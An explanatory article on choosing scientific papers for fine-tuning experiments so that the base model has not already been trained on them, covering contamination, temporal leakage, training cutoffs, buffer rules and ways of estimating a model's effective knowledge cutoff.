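# Choosing Fine-Tuning Literature That a Language Model Has Not Already Read

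## How a language model comes to have read a paper before fine-tuning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on trillions of words of web pages, code and books. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of texts. Researchers often fine-tune on scientific papers, either to bring a model up to date in a field or to study how training adds facts to a model. A difficulty for both purposes is that the model may already have been trained on those papers.

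Suppose a team downloads a model, fine-tunes it on everything a journal published in one year, and writes 500 questions about the findings. The model answers 210 correctly before fine-tuning and 310 afterwards. The journal is online, and its abstracts are probably in public databases too, so the developer's training data may already have included them. If it did, the extra 100 correct answers could come more from practice at answering this sort of question than from anything in the journal. The team can't tell from the two scores whether the model learned the findings during fine-tuning, so it has to find out what the developer trained the model on, and up to what date.

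### What enters at each stage

A language model is trained in several phases, each starting from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous phase produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes pretraining as the first phase, on a massive and varied corpus, and post-training as the last, on data that is often narrower in subject and orders of magnitude smaller. Any phase in between is called midtraining, and usually mixes specialized material such as code and mathematics with more of the general corpus.

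In pretraining, the model goes through text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predicts the next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. "Reading" here means only this process. The objective treats journal articles and forum posts the same way, and it doesn't record when a text was published.

Few developers disclose their pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of them, and academic PDFs supply 13.6%, or 805 billion tokens from about 84 million documents. Papers from the preprint server arXiv, in their LaTeX source, add another 0.86%. The institute deliberately collected academic work by starting its PDF crawler from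 academic sites and paper repositories. Midtraining adds about 5 billion tokens from a higher-quality subset of the same PDFs, and a final phase, which teaches the model to handle long inputs, uses the collection again because papers are long. The model can therefore train on the same article two or three times before its release.

In post-training, the developer teaches a text predictor to follow instructions by training it on example conversations, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on tasks where a program scores the outcome. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained separate versions of its largest open model for domains that included search, tool use and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and then trained that model on demonstrations. Developers often assemble post-training data late, so it can be newer than most of the pretraining corpus.

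Training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. The K2 Team put instruction-style conversations into pretraining as plain text, and about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning a model or program wrote them. For one portion, the team retrieved documents from its own corpus and had another model write new texts from them, in genres ranging from research abstracts to lesson plans. A document's content can therefore enter the training data a second time in different words, possibly without the title or the authors' names.

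Fine-tuning here means the training that experimenters do themselves. Researchers who train a model on a large number of papers often call this step "continued" or "domain-adaptive" pretraining, even when the developer has already released the model. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes an example from fusion research. The researchers took a 49-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and trained it on roughly 1.3 million scientific documents, about 17 billion tokens. They excluded the papers from which they had drawn their test questions, but the model's developers could already have used those papers in earlier stages of training.

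### Why papers are so common in the corpora

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an openly licensed corpus, reports that scholarly text appears in nearly all large pretraining datasets and attributes the text's availability to open-access mandates and academic custom. arXiv alone offers more than 2.4 million papers for bulk download. *Common Corpus* (2025), another open collection, describes scientific content as a primary focus of training data because of its effect on a model's reasoning. Developers who want a model that reasons well therefore have a motive to look for papers beyond those a web crawl picks up.

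The training data may also contain the same article in several forms. The K2 Team's sources include arXiv, PhilPapers, abstracts and full texts from the Semantic Scholar collection S2ORC, PubMed abstracts, full articles from PubMed Central, and general web crawls. The team removed duplicates across the sources, but an abstract, its full article and a blog post about either are different documents, so all three may remain.

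A paywall only somewhat reduces the chance that a model has read a paper. The Allen Institute's crawler did not bypass paywalls, so articles behind them should be rarer in that PDF collection, but other developers can buy access. According to *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*, the trade body STM's summary of a British report, deals for training data had emerged by 2023, and all major academic publishers are expected to take part in licensing. A team that picks a subscription journal can't see these contracts, so it can only guess whether a model has read the journal.

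### Stated cutoffs, contamination and temporal leakage

The first evidence about exposure is usually the stated cutoff, the date at which the developer says the model's training data or knowledge ends. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research taste in models and human researchers, uses reference papers from January to August 2026. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the data cutoff of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so that model may have seen the papers from January to March and should not have seen the later ones. The other three 2026 models in the comparison had no stated data cutoff, so *IdeaTaste* could not divide the papers for them. A stated cutoff can also differ from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model measurably knows a given source or subject.

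Contamination is the presence of test items, or text that reveals their answers, in earlier training data. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, define it as direct or near-duplicate overlap between benchmark examples and the pretraining corpus. The K2 Team lists three ways such copies get into training data: web pages quote test items, other people build synthetic data from them, and public datasets sometimes include the test portion by mistake.

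For questions about papers, the narrow sense of contamination misses most of the problem. A researcher may have written the question "Did the drug lower blood pressure in the trial?" yesterday, so no copy of it exists anywhere, but the abstract on PubMed still contains the answer. Developers try to clean their corpora, usually by searching for wording shared with tests. The K2 Team searched for matching runs of eight tokens, extended and scored each match, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. It acknowledges that this method would miss a paraphrased or translated item, and a question about a finding is nearly always a paraphrase of the paper that reports it. A developer also can only search for tests that exist at the time, and the fine-tuning team's 500 questions had not yet been written.

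Temporal leakage is contamination in which a model has learned from text written after the date from which it is supposed to predict. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe it with two dates: $t_0$, when the forecast is supposedly made, and $T$, the model's training cutoff. If $T$ is later than $t_0$, the training data contain text written between the two. Their example is the question of whether a certain country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. A model whose data run past the end of that quarter may have learned the outcome from news reports, and can recall it while appearing to forecast it. This can happen even if the question never appears in the training data, because news coverage reports the events that determine the answer. Zhang and Stadie distinguish answer leakage, where the model has memorized the outcome, from evidence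 leakage, where it has learned only later information that correlates with the outcome.

Pretraining data can also include scientific papers that a forecasting test is meant to hold out. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), forecasters receive only papers from before a given date and must predict the papers of the following months. The researchers date each paper by its first submission, so that a later revision can't move an old paper into the target set. They also point out that limiting the input does not rule out that the underlying model saw the target papers in pretraining.

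### What a rise in score can reflect

Some of the team's hundred extra correct answers may be new knowledge, meaning that the weights did not hold the finding before fine-tuning and now do. Most people mean this when they say a model learned something from a paper.

The gain may also come from a new skill that the model can apply to papers in general. It might have learned the form of answer the grader expects, or which results are plausible in this field. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that fine-tuning can teach procedural skills as well as declarative facts.

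Learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it are hard to separate in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model meets the fact and its phrasing together. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate them. In its motivating example, a model trained on sentences like "The capital of X is Y" may complete that sentence correctly but fail when the prompt is "The capital of X:". The researchers therefore trained models in two steps. In the first, one model saw a set of facts in five phrasings, while another saw the same facts only as statements. In the second, both models trained on the same new facts, all written as statements. Any later difference in how well the models answer prompts about the new facts must come from the practice with phrasings, since the first step did not include those facts.

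Easier recall is the remaining possibility, and the one that earlier exposure makes likely. The finding was in the weights all along but the question failed to bring it out, and fine-tuning made it accessible. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a familiar case: a model can state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. They turn the distinction into a test. Ask a question $q$ several times and let the grade be the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark right or wrong,

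$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model *encodes* a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one prompt that recreates the fact's original context, such as the source passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for every question in a set that varies the phrasing and the direction. Facts that the model encodes but does not know are the candidates for easier recall.

The most natural safeguard is to quiz the base model first. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) does this with 1,000 sampled questions per dataset, and in some runs discards every fact the base model already answers. This removes facts the model can already produce on request, but it is less effective against facts the model has stored and can't yet produce, because one failed question shows only that the fact is not known in Calderon and colleagues'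 sense. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that the model does not reliably give when it always takes its most likely output, but that appear when it samples several answers with some randomness. A team that asks each question once will probably miss these facts and later count them as new knowledge.

It helps to use a harder test, which prompts the model with the opening words of a passage and takes several samples for each item. If the model continues the passage correctly, that is good evidence that it has stored the text. Failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because another prompt might have worked. The main advantage of using dates is that they don't depend on the prompt, since a model can't have stored a paper written after its training data was collected.

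The team could also hold back some of the journal's papers from fine-tuning and write questions about those. If the score on these questions rises by 15 percentage points, most of the team's 20-point gain, from 42% to 62%, probably has little to do with the particular findings in the training set. But this comparison is also confounded if the base model had read the held-back papers, because fine-tuning on the journal's other papers could make them easier to recall too.

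### Teaching knowledge and teaching a skill

The purpose of the experiment determines what material the model must not have seen. If the aim is to teach the model new findings, the papers used for fine-tuning must themselves be new to it.

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) starts with papers in ten fields from at least three months before a model's knowledge cutoff, then finds papers that cite them and came out at least three months after it. The model is to be taught the later papers. For each one, another model writes a claim that the paper supports and a related claim that it does not, and the model under study has to judge whether each claim is supported, given the claim and the paper's title. Guessing would get half of these right, so an answer counts as correct only if the model also appears confident, for example by answering the same way across three paraphrases. Before the update, *SCIENCEMETER*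 drops every claim from the new papers on which the model is already confident. It then measures knowledge acquisition as the share of the remaining claims that go from unknown to correct. The quiz can detect a finding that circulated before its paper came out, and the date rule makes it less likely that the model has already stored the answer to a claim on which it shows low confidence.

Other experiments use papers as training data. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of older ideas. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contains at least one idea that appeared after June 1, 2024, the model's cutoff, and the paper search that assists the model returns nothing from after that date. The whole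 result would be in doubt if GPT-4.1 had already read the test papers. Having read the older papers would at worst make the training less useful, because a model that remembers how a comparison came out gets little practice in predicting it.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) similarly draws its training examples from 2024 machine-learning conference papers and tests against those from 2025. This split keeps the test papers out of the fine-tuning data, but the base model could already have been trained on them unless its data ends before they became public.

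How much of the literature must be new to the model depends on the purpose of fine-tuning. A team that wants to teach a model to judge manuscripts in its field can train on thirty years of back issues and needs only a modest set of recent papers for the test. If the team instead wants to know whether the model learned a journal volume's findings from fine-tuning on it, the whole volume must be new to the model, so the team should choose the base model first and then the publication year.

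## Why the base model is chosen before the publication year

A team that downloads a finished model can't change its cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, without training another model from scratch. The publication year is much easier to change, since that only takes editing two dates in a database query. So it makes sense to choose the model first, look up its cutoff, and use that to work out which papers the experiment can include.

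### The rule for each kind of experiment

Let $T$ be the base model's cutoff and $t(p)$ the first public date of a paper $p$, meaning the earliest day on which anyone could read any version of it, including a preprint. Let $b$ be a buffer, a gap of some months that the team leaves after the cutoff in case either date is wrong. If the aim is to teach the model new findings, every paper $p$ in the fine-tuning set $F$ has to satisfy

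$$t(p) > T + b.$$

The test questions need no separate condition, because they ask about the same papers.

If the aim is to teach a skill, the condition applies to the test instead. Every test item $q$ has to satisfy

$$t(q) > \max\Bigl(T + b,\ \max_{p \in F} t(p)\Bigr).$$

Each test item must be later than the cutoff plus the buffer, and later than the last fine-tuning paper. The fine-tuning papers can be as old as the team likes.

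The last fine-tuning paper matters even when the model has an early cutoff, but it is easy to forget because such a model already looks safe. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* warns that for forecasters trained on papers "earlier training cutoffs alone are insufficient", since the fine-tuning labels must also be separate from the test papers. If the fine-tuning set contains an October paper that reports how a September method performed, and the test asks about that method, the experimenters have leaked the answer through the fine-tuning set.

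A milder problem is that a model trained on papers from the test period learns what that period was like, even if no paper gives an answer away. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned models to predict whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted or rejected a submission. A model that reads images of the pages got 62.6% of the 2026 decisions right when its training papers stopped at the 2025 conference, and 66.5% when other 2026 papers were added. A text-only model barely changed, going from 63.5% to 63.7%. ICLR had cut its discussion phase short in 2026, and the added papers probably taught the image model something about how that year differed. Training on the same year's papers is fine for sorting that year's submissions, but the resulting score overstates how well the model would do on the next year's. *RATIO* (2026), which trains search models on computer science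 papers, also got substantially higher scores in pilot experiments when it did not split the papers by time.

These two conditions are derived from what a cutoff means, but several studies work in the order they imply. *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on promoting entertainment content, is unusually explicit about this order. The latest disclosed cutoff among its models is December 2025, so it evaluates only on content released since January 1, 2026. With $b = 0$, this leaves no room for error in the developers' stated cutoffs.

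Developers often give only the month of the cutoff, which leaves $T$ ambiguous by up to 30 days. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark on recovering research ideas from bibliographies, uses the last day of the month, which is the safer choice.

### A calendar for December 2026

Suppose the team starts in December 2026, collects papers up to the end of November, and uses a three-month buffer. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists the cutoffs that developers report for eight recent models. Four of these have open weights, so the team could download and fine-tune them. The table applies the rule to those four, with papers from September to November held back.

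| Base model | Reported cutoff | First usable month | Fine-tuning papers | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | January 2026 | January–August (8 months) | September–November |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | March 2026 | March–August (6 months) | September–November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | April 2026 | April–August (5 months) | September–November |
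| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | May 2026 | May–August (4 months) | September–November |

For Qwen3.8 27B, the training data end by September 30, 2025 and the buffer runs through December, so all eleven months of 2026 are usable. For GLM 5.3, the data may run to January 31, 2026 and the buffer runs through April.

The team might describe its material as "the literature of 2026", which is a sound choice with Qwen3.8 but not with GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 may have seen the January papers, and those from the next three months are too close to its cutoff to assume they are unseen. These early months can contain a large share of the papers. Across the four research areas of *IdeaTaste*, about 35% of the reference papers date from January to March, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite may have seen them. The overlap did no visible harm there, since the four methods under comparison ranked the same on the possibly seen papers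 and on the later ones. But *IdeaTaste* could only check this because the model's cutoff was known.

In a knowledge experiment, the three held-back months are the control for practice and general skill. They are a sound control because the base model wasn't trained on them either. In a skill experiment, the held-back months are the test. The choice between Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3 matters much less there, because either model can be trained on decades of papers up to August and tested on the same three months.

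### An experiment on new knowledge

*SCIENCEMETER*, which teaches models claims from papers newer than their cutoffs, sets its publication windows by each model's cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, the "prior" papers run from October 2022 to September 2023, the "new" papers from March to November 2024, and the "future" papers from December 2024 to February 1, 2025. For HoneyBee, a materials-science model with a cutoff of October 2023, the new papers start in January 2024.

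The three-month buffer allows for papers that go online before their official publication date. For Llama 3.1, the gap is three months if counted from December 1 to March 1, but only two if the training data ran to December 31. The difference is probably harmless, but a team copying this design should decide whether to count from the start or end of the cutoff month.

The dataset contains 5,148 triplets, each with a prior, a new and a future paper on the same topic. The model never trains on the future papers, so it has to judge their claims from what it has learned, which tests something closer to a skill. Because the future window starts after the last new paper, this part of the design also meets the second inequality.

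Across two models and two tasks in computer science, the best method for each goal preserved 85.9% of what the model already had right, acquired 71.7% of the previously unknown claims from new papers, and correctly projected 37.7% of the future claims. No single method achieved all three. The 71.7% depends on putting the new paper's abstract into the prompt at question time, as some of the five methods do, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning alone can teach. After standard instruction tuning, without the abstract in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B acquired 38.9% of the claims and became confidently wrong about another 28.3%, while the rest stayed unknown. Both the dates and the prior quiz indicate that the claims were new to the model, so the 38.9% is reasonable evidence of learning, apart from whatever the model gained by getting better at the task.

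### An experiment on a skill

Wen and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would do better, also based their cutoff date, June 1, 2024, on the model. Only one idea in each test pair has to be later than the cutoff. The other can be older because nobody could have published a comparison of the two before the newer idea existed.

With a paper search, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning and 77% after. On a subset of 45 language-processing pairs, the system scored 64.4%, and a majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9%. Wen and colleagues then tested the system on ideas that had never appeared online, from a study in which researchers had implemented 35 new proposals. It predicted 63.6% of the outcomes correctly.

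The strength of this separation depends on what "published" means. The pairs come from papers at ten conferences, including CVPR, ACL and NeurIPS, and Wen and colleagues don't state whether they dated an idea by the conference or by its first preprint. CVPR 2024 took place in June 2024, but its authors submitted their papers the previous November, and many probably posted preprints in between. If the conference date decided the split, some test papers could have been in GPT-4.1's pretraining data. The paper search could also have returned them, because it accepts anything posted to arXiv before June 1.

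Two results suggest that any such leak was small. Untuned models with the same search did no better than guessing, which would be odd if the search often found the answers. GPT-4.1 could still have memorized results that fine-tuning made easier to recall. The test on unpublished ideas rules this out, since no model had read them, but it has only 33 usable pairs. A score of 21 out of 33 has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%, so it is about as consistent with guessing as with 77% accuracy.

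A preprint check isn't difficult and would settle more of this. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) collected about 25,000 papers dated January 2024 to October 2025, compared their titles and abstracts with arXiv preprints up to the end of 2023, and removed the matches. A manual search for 200 of the remaining papers found an earlier version of one (0.5%). The same check for Wen and colleagues would use arXiv preprints up to June 1, 2024.

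### What goes wrong in the reverse order

Now suppose the team picks the year first. It collects the literature of 2026, writes its questions, and runs everything with Qwen3.8 27B. A month later a colleague points out that GLM 5.3 is stronger, so the team changes the model's name in a configuration file and runs it again. Four of the eleven months no longer satisfy the inequality, but nothing in the output shows this. The code still works, and the scores probably go up, as everyone expected from a stronger model.

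Any pair of model and year that satisfies the inequality is sound, whichever the team chose first. Konan and colleagues openly chose the year first. They wanted to predict ICLR decisions from 2025 onwards, so they looked for the newest Qwen generation that plausibly predates the public 2025 decisions, and settled on Qwen2.5. ICLR posts submissions online during review, so the model may have been trained on some of the papers, but the test is to predict the decisions, which came later.

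A drawback of this approach is that a 2026 study ends up with a model from 2024. The choice also has to be made again whenever the test changes. Konan and colleagues later added a second set of papers from arXiv, with a test that reaches back to 2024, and report that they did not use this set to choose the model. Some of those 2024 papers and their outcomes would have been public before Qwen2.5's cutoff, which they give as December 2024, so the model is poorly separated from that part of the arXiv test, though it is well separated from the original test.

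They also tested a newer base model. Qwen3-8B, whose April 2025 cutoff falls after the 2025 decisions, scored 65% on the ICLR test, against 66% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the swap did not inflate the result in this case. GPT-5.5, a larger model with a December 2025 cutoff, did show signs of exposure. When shown only a title, it claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the 2025 papers and 7% of the 2026 papers. Its claims about those decisions were no better than chance after allowing for its habit of answering "accept". I would not generalize from this to questions about findings, because a model may well retain a one-word decision on a web page less reliably than a finding repeated in the abstract, the article and later citations.

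Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, also based their test year on where their training papers stopped, rather than on the base models. They trained models to predict which of two papers would collect more citations, using 720,341 pairs from papers through 2024, and tested them on 904 pairs from 2025. The base models include versions of Qwen3 with July 2025 in their names, so part of 2025 may lie inside their data. Tong and colleagues therefore repeated the test on only those papers that came out after each base model's release, and the gains persisted. A model can't have trained on anything later than its own release, so the release date is a safe substitute for $T$ when the developer states no cutoff. However, using it may exclude many months of usable papers, because the data may have ended well before the release.

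Without a known training cutoff, researchers have to argue that the model has not already seen the test data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses Qwen3, for which it found no official cutoff. It argues that leakage is unlikely to explain its results, partly because the right answer depends on how its own pipeline combines the benchmark scores. This is plausible, but a model that has memorized which method won would still have a large advantage. The study's better evidence comes from a second base model, Llama 3.1, which has a December 2023 cutoff and was tested on entries from 2024 onwards.

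### When an experiment compares several models

If several base models take the same test, the latest cutoff among them applies to all of them. In the inequalities, $T$ becomes $\max_m T_m$ over all the models $m$. A team that fine-tunes both Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 on new findings must use findings published from May 2026 onward for both, and lose the four extra months that Qwen3.8 alone would have allowed. *CGBench* (2025), a clinical genetics benchmark, uses the November 2024 cutoff of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the boundary for every model when it compares scores from before and after a cutoff.

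Studies that start from a calendar year tend to have trouble excluding papers the models may have seen. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) included a group of "recent" papers intended to postdate the models' cutoffs. Most 2026 AI conference proceedings were not yet in the index at the time of sampling, so the study extended that group back to 2025. Some of those papers predate Claude Sonnet 4.6's August 2025 cutoff but postdate the cutoffs of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Differences between the models on these papers could therefore come from exposure as well as ability.

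Sometimes no publication window falls after every model's cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has a slice of 254 human-written puzzles from May and June 2026. Six of its nine models have cutoffs of April 30 or earlier, but the developers of the other three state June 2026. Moving the boundary past June would have left no puzzles, so the slice is clean for only six models, as *Puzzling-Bench* acknowledges. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) uses a slice of papers from May to August 2026 and left out Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff falls within that period. Wen and colleagues likewise excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its cutoff was five months later than their boundary.

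Another option is to move the boundary for only one model. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a frozen collection of evidence and asked them to forecast what happened afterwards, such as which papers would be cited most. The evidence stops in January 2025 for most models, but on September 1, 2025 for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is August 31. This keeps each model's forecasts separate from its training data. However, GPT-5.2 gets about eight more months of evidence and a much shorter period to forecast, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others'.

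Using the same window for every model isn't perfectly fair either. In *ECP-Bench*, content from 2026 comes just after GPT-5.5's cutoff but more than two years after Llama 3.1's. Neither model was trained on that content, but Llama 3.1's training data includes less about the world it comes from.

### A test year expires

A publication year that is safe today will not stay safe, because developers keep training newer models on newer text. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, lets models use papers from October 2023 to October 2024 and tests their forecasts on the following year. In February 2026 the institute wrote that there was "no risk of contamination", because much of the data came after the cutoffs of leading models. That was a weak basis for the claim even then, since the rest of the data could still have been in the training text. By that autumn, seven of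 the eight models that Li and colleagues list had cutoffs of November 2025 or later, so their training period covered the entire test year. For the eighth, Qwen3.8 27B, October 2025 was the only month of the test year after the cutoff.

Li and colleagues are more careful about their own test, which uses papers from July to September 2026. They write that these papers will no longer be separate from the models' training data once the models' reported cutoffs pass September 2026, and they expect to build a new window for each generation of models. For coding tasks, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes collecting tasks continuously and deciding which are eligible separately for each model. One of its author's frameworks also stores the split between earlier and later tasks in every result record, so the author can recompute the scores without rerunning the models if a developer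 corrects a cutoff or someone finds an earlier version of a task.

Like test questions, the fine-tuning papers in a knowledge experiment stop being usable once a newer model may have read them in training. A team that repeats its 2026 experiment on a model from late 2027 therefore needs new papers, and the two results will then come from different models and different papers. Papers published after the newer model's training cutoff are also new to any model with an earlier cutoff, so the team can fine-tune the old model on them too and compare both models on the same material.

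### A stronger model or more unseen literature

For each month later that a base model's cutoff falls, there is one less month of papers available for teaching it new knowledge. Li and colleagues found that GLM 5.3 passed 81% of their biomedical tasks when it had data and tools, against 56% for Qwen3.8 27B, so there is good reason to want the newer model. But GLM 5.3 leaves four months of fine-tuning papers, compared with eight for Qwen3.8. A model with the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5 would leave only October and November, which is shorter than the held-back period alone.

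How much this matters depends on the field. Four months of machine-learning papers is still thousands of documents, while a small quarterly journal publishes only one or two issues in that time. A team studying such a journal should probably accept an older model.

When fine-tuning is meant to teach a skill, an older model can be a poor choice. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff is September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs. It improved from 45.0% to 53.7%, while GPT-4.1 reached 77%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. Exposure to test preprints would also favor GPT-4.1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed. Still, a model with a 2021 cutoff lacks much of the work that the 2024 ideas build on, and that probably makes some difference.

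*IdeaScientist* (2026), a system of agents that proposes research ideas, calls its boundary of January 1, 2026 a "pragmatic tradeoff between model capability and temporal validity", and draws its training, validation and test papers from after that date. It did not require every model's cutoff to be earlier, but it asked each of five models about ten of the later papers and found no reliable recall. Ten papers is a small sample. If a model had read a fifth of the target papers, there would still be about an 11% chance that ten chosen at random included none it had read. *IdeaScientist* says that the result does not prove the models were unaware of every target.

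*RATIO* had to balance more constraints in splitting its papers by date. Its training papers run to September 30, 2025, its validation papers from October to December, and its test papers from January 1 to May 5, 2026. Earlier boundaries would have put the evaluation papers inside the likely pretraining periods of its models. A shorter test period would have left too few examples for one of its three tasks.

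The window shrinks further if the answer takes time to arrive. For example, if a skill test uses the number of citations a paper collects in its first year, the paper must be later than $T + b$ and at least twelve months old. In December 2026, with a three-month buffer, no paper meets both conditions even for Qwen3.8 27B, because its usable papers start in January 2026. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) had the same problem with stock returns. Counting only rankings made after a model's cutoff would have left nine to fourteen months of rankings for one-month returns, and at most two months for twelve-month returns. The paper used a looser rule, in which the return period only has to end after the cutoff, and acknowledges that the test cannot establish the absence of leakage.

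### Fixing both choices before the first test score

A team that has seen test scores can no longer choose the model or the year neutrally. Suppose it tries three base models on the same 2026 test and keeps the one that scores best. That model may score best because it has a later cutoff and was trained on some of the test papers. Choosing by test score therefore favors models whose training data includes test papers.

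The same applies to the year, even without any leakage. Imagine five candidate test periods with 400 questions each, and a model whose true accuracy is 60% in all of them. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the best of five independent scores lies on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true value. A team that reports only its best period would thus report almost 63%, with nearly 3 points of pure luck.

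*Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models to forecast real-world events, avoids this by fixing the training procedure in advance, with no validation set and no selection on held-out examples. It trains on predictions dated July 1, 2024 to January 30, 2025, and tests on predictions from February 1 onwards. Most teams will want to compare a few models or settings before testing, which requires a separate validation period. This period should satisfy the same inequality as the test period, or the comparison will favor any model already trained on the validation papers. With GLM 5.3 in the December 2026 calendar, a skill experiment could train on papers up to April, validate on papers from May to August, and test on those from September to November only after every choice is final.

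## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

The calendar in the previous section takes each model's cutoff from its developer. Developers are often vague about what the date covers, and some don't publish one, so researchers have developed ways to measure where a model's knowledge ends. These measurements can show that a model knows things from after its stated cutoff, but they are much weaker evidence that it has not read papers from before that date.

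### What developers publish

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, and doesn't tie it to a stage of training. Anthropic has used two dates for its Claude models. The training data cutoff is the date at which the training data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. In one version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, both dates are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025 and the training data cutoff is January 2026. A team choosing papers needs the training data cutoff, because the training data can include papers published after the reliable knowledge cutoff.

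Readers can easily pick up the wrong date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but the table in Anthropic's overview lists that as the model's reliable knowledge date. Anyone relying on the help page would set $T$ five months too early for Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page does give the training data date. By October 2026, Anthropic had reduced the overview to one date per current model and moved the pairs of dates to a separate site.

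In the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

European law requires developers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the latest month in which the developer collected training data and whether training continues on newer data. That month is close to the date a fine-tuning team needs, but developers' answers can be less exact. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) gave the "knowledge cut-off date", January 2025, and added that it may update models afterwards. Google gave the same answer for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, so a team can't tell from the summary whether its copy includes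 later data. The summary may also be out of date, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers who train a model further should update it every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

Some developers leave the date out of the model card. DeepSeek (2026) describes the pretraining and later training data of DeepSeek V4 without saying when either ends. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, took its cutoff for the smaller version, V4-Flash, from DeepSeek's separate training summary, which says that some of the data dates from no later than about May 2025. The developer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reports no cutoff, so *Re-Search* used an outside estimate of December 2024.

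### Why asking the model doesn't work

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were asked for their own cutoff, their answers were often years off. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, while OpenAI gives the cutoff as mid-2024.

An experiment by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, suggests a reason. They prompted two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to name the current year. After pretraining, the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016. After training on example conversations, both models answered 2023 every time, the most common year in those conversations. A version of the smaller model trained on conversations without years answered 2021. A model's answer about dates therefore depends heavily on a small, late part of its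 training and is weak evidence about the rest. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) accordingly measures what a model claims to know separately from what it answers correctly, using 2,226 facts.

### Perplexity on dated versions of a page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff in *Dated Data*. They define it separately for each resource, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. A model can therefore have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for a newspaper.

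Their measure of a match is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives every actual token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model usually has lower perplexity on text it has trained on, especially if that text appeared many times.

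The procedure for Wikipedia goes as follows:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited pages, and download a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
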